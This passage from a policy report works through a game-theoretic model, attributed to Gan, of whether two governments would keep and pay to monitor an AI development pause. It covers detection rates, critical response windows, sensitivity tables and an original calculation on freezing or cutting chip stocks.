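Gan next asks whether two governments would keep such an agreement and pay for the monitoring it needs. At a review date, each decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Gan gives each government a value of 1 for surviving and 4 more for full control over what AI makes possible. The two share that control equally if both pause or both race. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for development and 0.2 for pausing.

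| What happens | Assumed chance of catastrophe | Payoff to this country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, a country that pauses along with its rival gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Both countries prefer this to a race, but without monitoring they race, because each does better by advancing regardless of what the other does.

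Monitoring changes this by producing evidence of cheating at random times. If the evidence arrives within the response window, the other country restarts its own development, and the violator gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. If it arrives later, the violator keeps its 3.2. A government that expects to be caught in time with probability q can therefore expect

3.2 − 2.2q

from cheating. This equals the 2.5 it gets from complying when q is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At the start of the pause, when the follower's window is 12 months, monitoring that would find an ongoing violation once every 31 months on average is enough to deter it.

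A 32% chance of detection also means that 68% of attempts would succeed. Deterrence in this sense requires only that a government with the values Gan chose would expect no net gain from cheating. A leader who is slightly more ambitious or more optimistic about secrecy would cheat, and would probably succeed. This is a much weaker guarantee than passing the four-part test, which requires that other states be able to stop a violation in time.

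Better monitoring would catch more violations but cost more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0). Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times the average number of findings it would produce per month, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month (1.5/27), or about one every 18 months. Monitoring at this rate has a 32% chance of catching a violation in time only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

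The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
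| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The same limit on spending rules out a high detection rate at any date. The most monitoring the two governments would pay for has only a 49% chance of catching a violation within 12 months. A 90% chance would require a window of more than 41 months.

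### What makes the agreement last longer or end sooner

The date of month 18.9 is sensitive to several of these inputs, as Gan shows by changing one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
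| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps a great deal because governments can then afford to deter cheating within a shorter window of 3.45 months. By month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, the follower would need at least as much time to catch up as the pause has left, so the scheduled restart would come first and the game stops applying.

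Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. If governments needed three months to decide and two to act, as in the earlier example of the four-part test, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 11.89 months. The catch-up time would fall below that level within about the first two weeks of the pause.

Shared safety work also lengthens the agreement. If both countries do equal amounts of safety research and let each other verify it, the risk while they cooperate falls. Cooperation is then worth more, so each government is less tempted to cheat and willing to spend more on monitoring. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause shows a 32% reduction in risk, and applying this to the game's 10% risk lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 10% was an assumed figure.

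Countries could also lengthen the window. Halving the rate of copying raises the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity raises it only to 13.3. Security against theft therefore lengthens the window more at first when the follower relies on copying. Slower growth in chips should matter more as the pause goes on, because the window shortens as chips accumulate.

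### Rivals at the same level

The main example makes the fairly generous assumption that the follower can do little without copying. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, but was still six months behind and copied nothing, at the start of the pause it would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the two governments would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin, because 4.4 months is longer than the 3.45 months it would then need.

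A larger lead can make up for the follower's stronger research. At the original monitoring cost, and again with no copying, the follower would have to be at least 11.6 months behind if it had as many chips as the leader, 7.3 months behind if it had half as many, and 4.9 months behind if it had a quarter as many.

In Gan's model, two equally capable countries pause at the start of the takeoff period. The response window is the time a violator's secret programme needs to build a decisive lead, meaning as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first Δ months of that period. If the window were defined as the time a follower needs to catch up, it would be zero, because a violator is ahead of an equal as soon as it advances at all.

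The formula follows from adding up research. Set the research speed at the start of the pause to 1. It doubles every 12 months, so after t months it is 2^(t/12). The total research in the first Δ months at full speed is the area under that curve:

research needed = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(Δ/12) − 1)

A violator that starts cheating in month d has been accumulating chips in the meantime, so its research begins at a speed of 2^(d/12). After τ months it has done

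research done = (12 / ln 2) × 2^(d/12) × (2^(τ/12) − 1)

Better models also speed up research, but they do not affect the comparison. Both programmes pass through the same levels of capability and get the same help from their models at each level. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for τ gives the response window:

τ = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12)]

This is Gan's formula written with powers of two. For a decisive lead of 12 months, 2^(Δ/12) − 1 is 1, and the rest is quick to work out:

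- A violator that starts in month 0 needs 12 × log₂(2) = 12 months.
- In month 12, it needs 12 × log₂(1.5) = 7.02 months.
- In month 24, it needs 12 × log₂(1.25) = 3.86 months.

The window shrinks faster than in the main example because none of the work depends on copying, so all of it speeds up as chips accumulate. With the same critical window of 6.89 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can never hold. If nothing short of completing the 18-month takeoff is decisive, it can hold until month 22.8.

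The earlier nine-month response, counted from the decision to cheat, would fit within this window only for about the first six and a half months of the pause. After that, the violator would gain its 12-month lead before other states could stop it.

### An original calculation: freezing or cutting the chips

Gan's paper does not examine an agreement that also stops the growth in chips. The following calculation is original to this report but uses Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. It assumes two equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months.

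The first step is to calculate how much research the violator needs to do. With Δ at 12, the formula above gives 12 / ln 2 = 12 / 0.693, or about 17.3 months of work at the starting speed. A full-speed programme finishes this work in 12 months only because its chips quadruple during that time.

If the agreement freezes computing power from the start, research speed stays at 1. The violator then needs 17.3 months whenever it begins.

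If the agreement cuts computing power to a quarter of the starting amount, research speed falls to a half, the square root of a quarter. The same work then takes 17.3 / 0.5 = 34.6 months, again regardless of the date.

The table adds a case with slower growth in chips, because Gan's rate may be too high for a country's whole stock. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), cites evidence that the computing used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but this is different from the number of chips installed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in total computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, while Gan's doubling time implies fourfold growth.

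| Computing power during the pause | Breakout begun in month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples each year | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Grows 2.6 times each year | 13.2 months | 8.9 months | 5.9 months |
| Frozen from the start | 17.3 months | 17.3 months | 17.3 months |
| Cut to a quarter at the start | 34.6 months | 34.6 months | 34.6 months |

At the start, a freeze adds only about five months to the breakout time. By month 24, it makes the breakout time more than four times as long as it is at Gan's growth rate, and the cut to a quarter makes it nine times as long. Slower growth only delays the decline. With growth of 2.6 times a year, the breakout time still falls to 6.89 months, but around month 20 instead of month 12.

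Both a freeze and a cut keep the window well above the critical length for as long as they last, and the nine-month response would fit within it at any date. But under a freeze, governments would lose some of the benefits of AI services, and the game's payoffs don't include that loss. If the loss made cooperation less attractive, governments would pay for less monitoring and need a longer window.

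A freeze has to come early to preserve much of the time to respond. If countries quadruple their chips in the first year and then stop, research speed stays at 2 and the breakout takes 8.7 months. If they stop after two years, it takes 4.3 months. To get back to 17.3 months after one year of growth, they would have to give up three-quarters of their chips.

Cutting chips also has diminishing returns under the square-root assumption. With a quarter of the chips, research would take twice as long, while a training run of fixed size would take four times as long. To lengthen this breakout to ten years, states would have to cut their chips to about 2% of the starting stock.

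If research speed were proportional to computing power, as in Cotra's model when AI does all the research, the 12-month breakout would shrink to 4.8 months after one year of growth and 1.5 months after two. Freezing computing power would hold it at 26 months, and cutting computing power to a quarter would hold it at 104. Davidson's figures for Plan A fall between this assumption and one in which research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power.

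The calculation leaves out hidden chips and any better methods developed during the pause, both of which would shorten the times in the table.

### How much the dates depend on chosen numbers

Gan says that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The other payoffs, the costs and the price of monitoring are also illustrative. Month 18.9 is therefore the result for one set of inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more reliable. As long as computing power keeps growing and speeds up research, a violator that starts later will need less time to finish.

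The agreement can hold for a much shorter time if the game uses the risks from Gan's own simulations. In those simulations, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the game. At that risk, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

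Gan also tries lowering the chance that full-speed development causes a catastrophe from 75% to 25%, but this doesn't solve the problem. The threat to restart becomes believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, so governments will pay less for monitoring. The agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or about three days, and until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In this model, a pause depends on governments fearing a race enough to pay for monitoring but not so much that they would refuse to join one.

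This difficulty comes from treating a restarted race as the only response. Governments might instead use sanctions, sabotage or force against the violator's data centres, as MIRI's draft allows. A government too frightened to race might be willing to do that, so the estimate of a narrow period from month 6.1 to 10.4 is probably too pessimistic for an agreement with other means of enforcement. But those responses would also take time, which would use up part of the same window.

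Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% risk, the lead and the catch-up time. Its staff spent less than a week on the proposals that contain these numbers. They said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe, and gave the takeoff period and the risk as examples. The length of the takeoff period hardly changes the date, as the 36-month case shows, but the risk clearly does.

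The game also leaves out false alarms. Its findings are always true, both governments see them, and a country that begins to cheat cannot reverse that decision. Real evidence would be more ambiguous, and governments would spend part of the window arguing about it. But repeated dealings between the two countries could discourage cheating, since each would risk losing future cooperation. Even when the conditions for an agreement are met, racing remains a stable outcome of the game, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

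In the main example, a breakout is complete when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen level, but overtaking may not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it.

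Breakout time needs a different endpoint when a halt is meant to prevent a dangerous model. The closest case in Gan's model has equal rivals and requires a breakout to complete the whole takeoff period, which ends with AI that surpasses top human experts. With chips quadrupling each year, that breakout takes 18 months at the start of the pause, 11.2 months after one year and 6.5 months after two. By the original calculation above, it would take about 32 months at any date if countries froze their chips from the start, and about 63 months if they cut them to a quarter. The danger could arrive somewhat before the end of takeoff, since Gan places three-quarters of the risk from full-speed development in the second half of the climb in capability.
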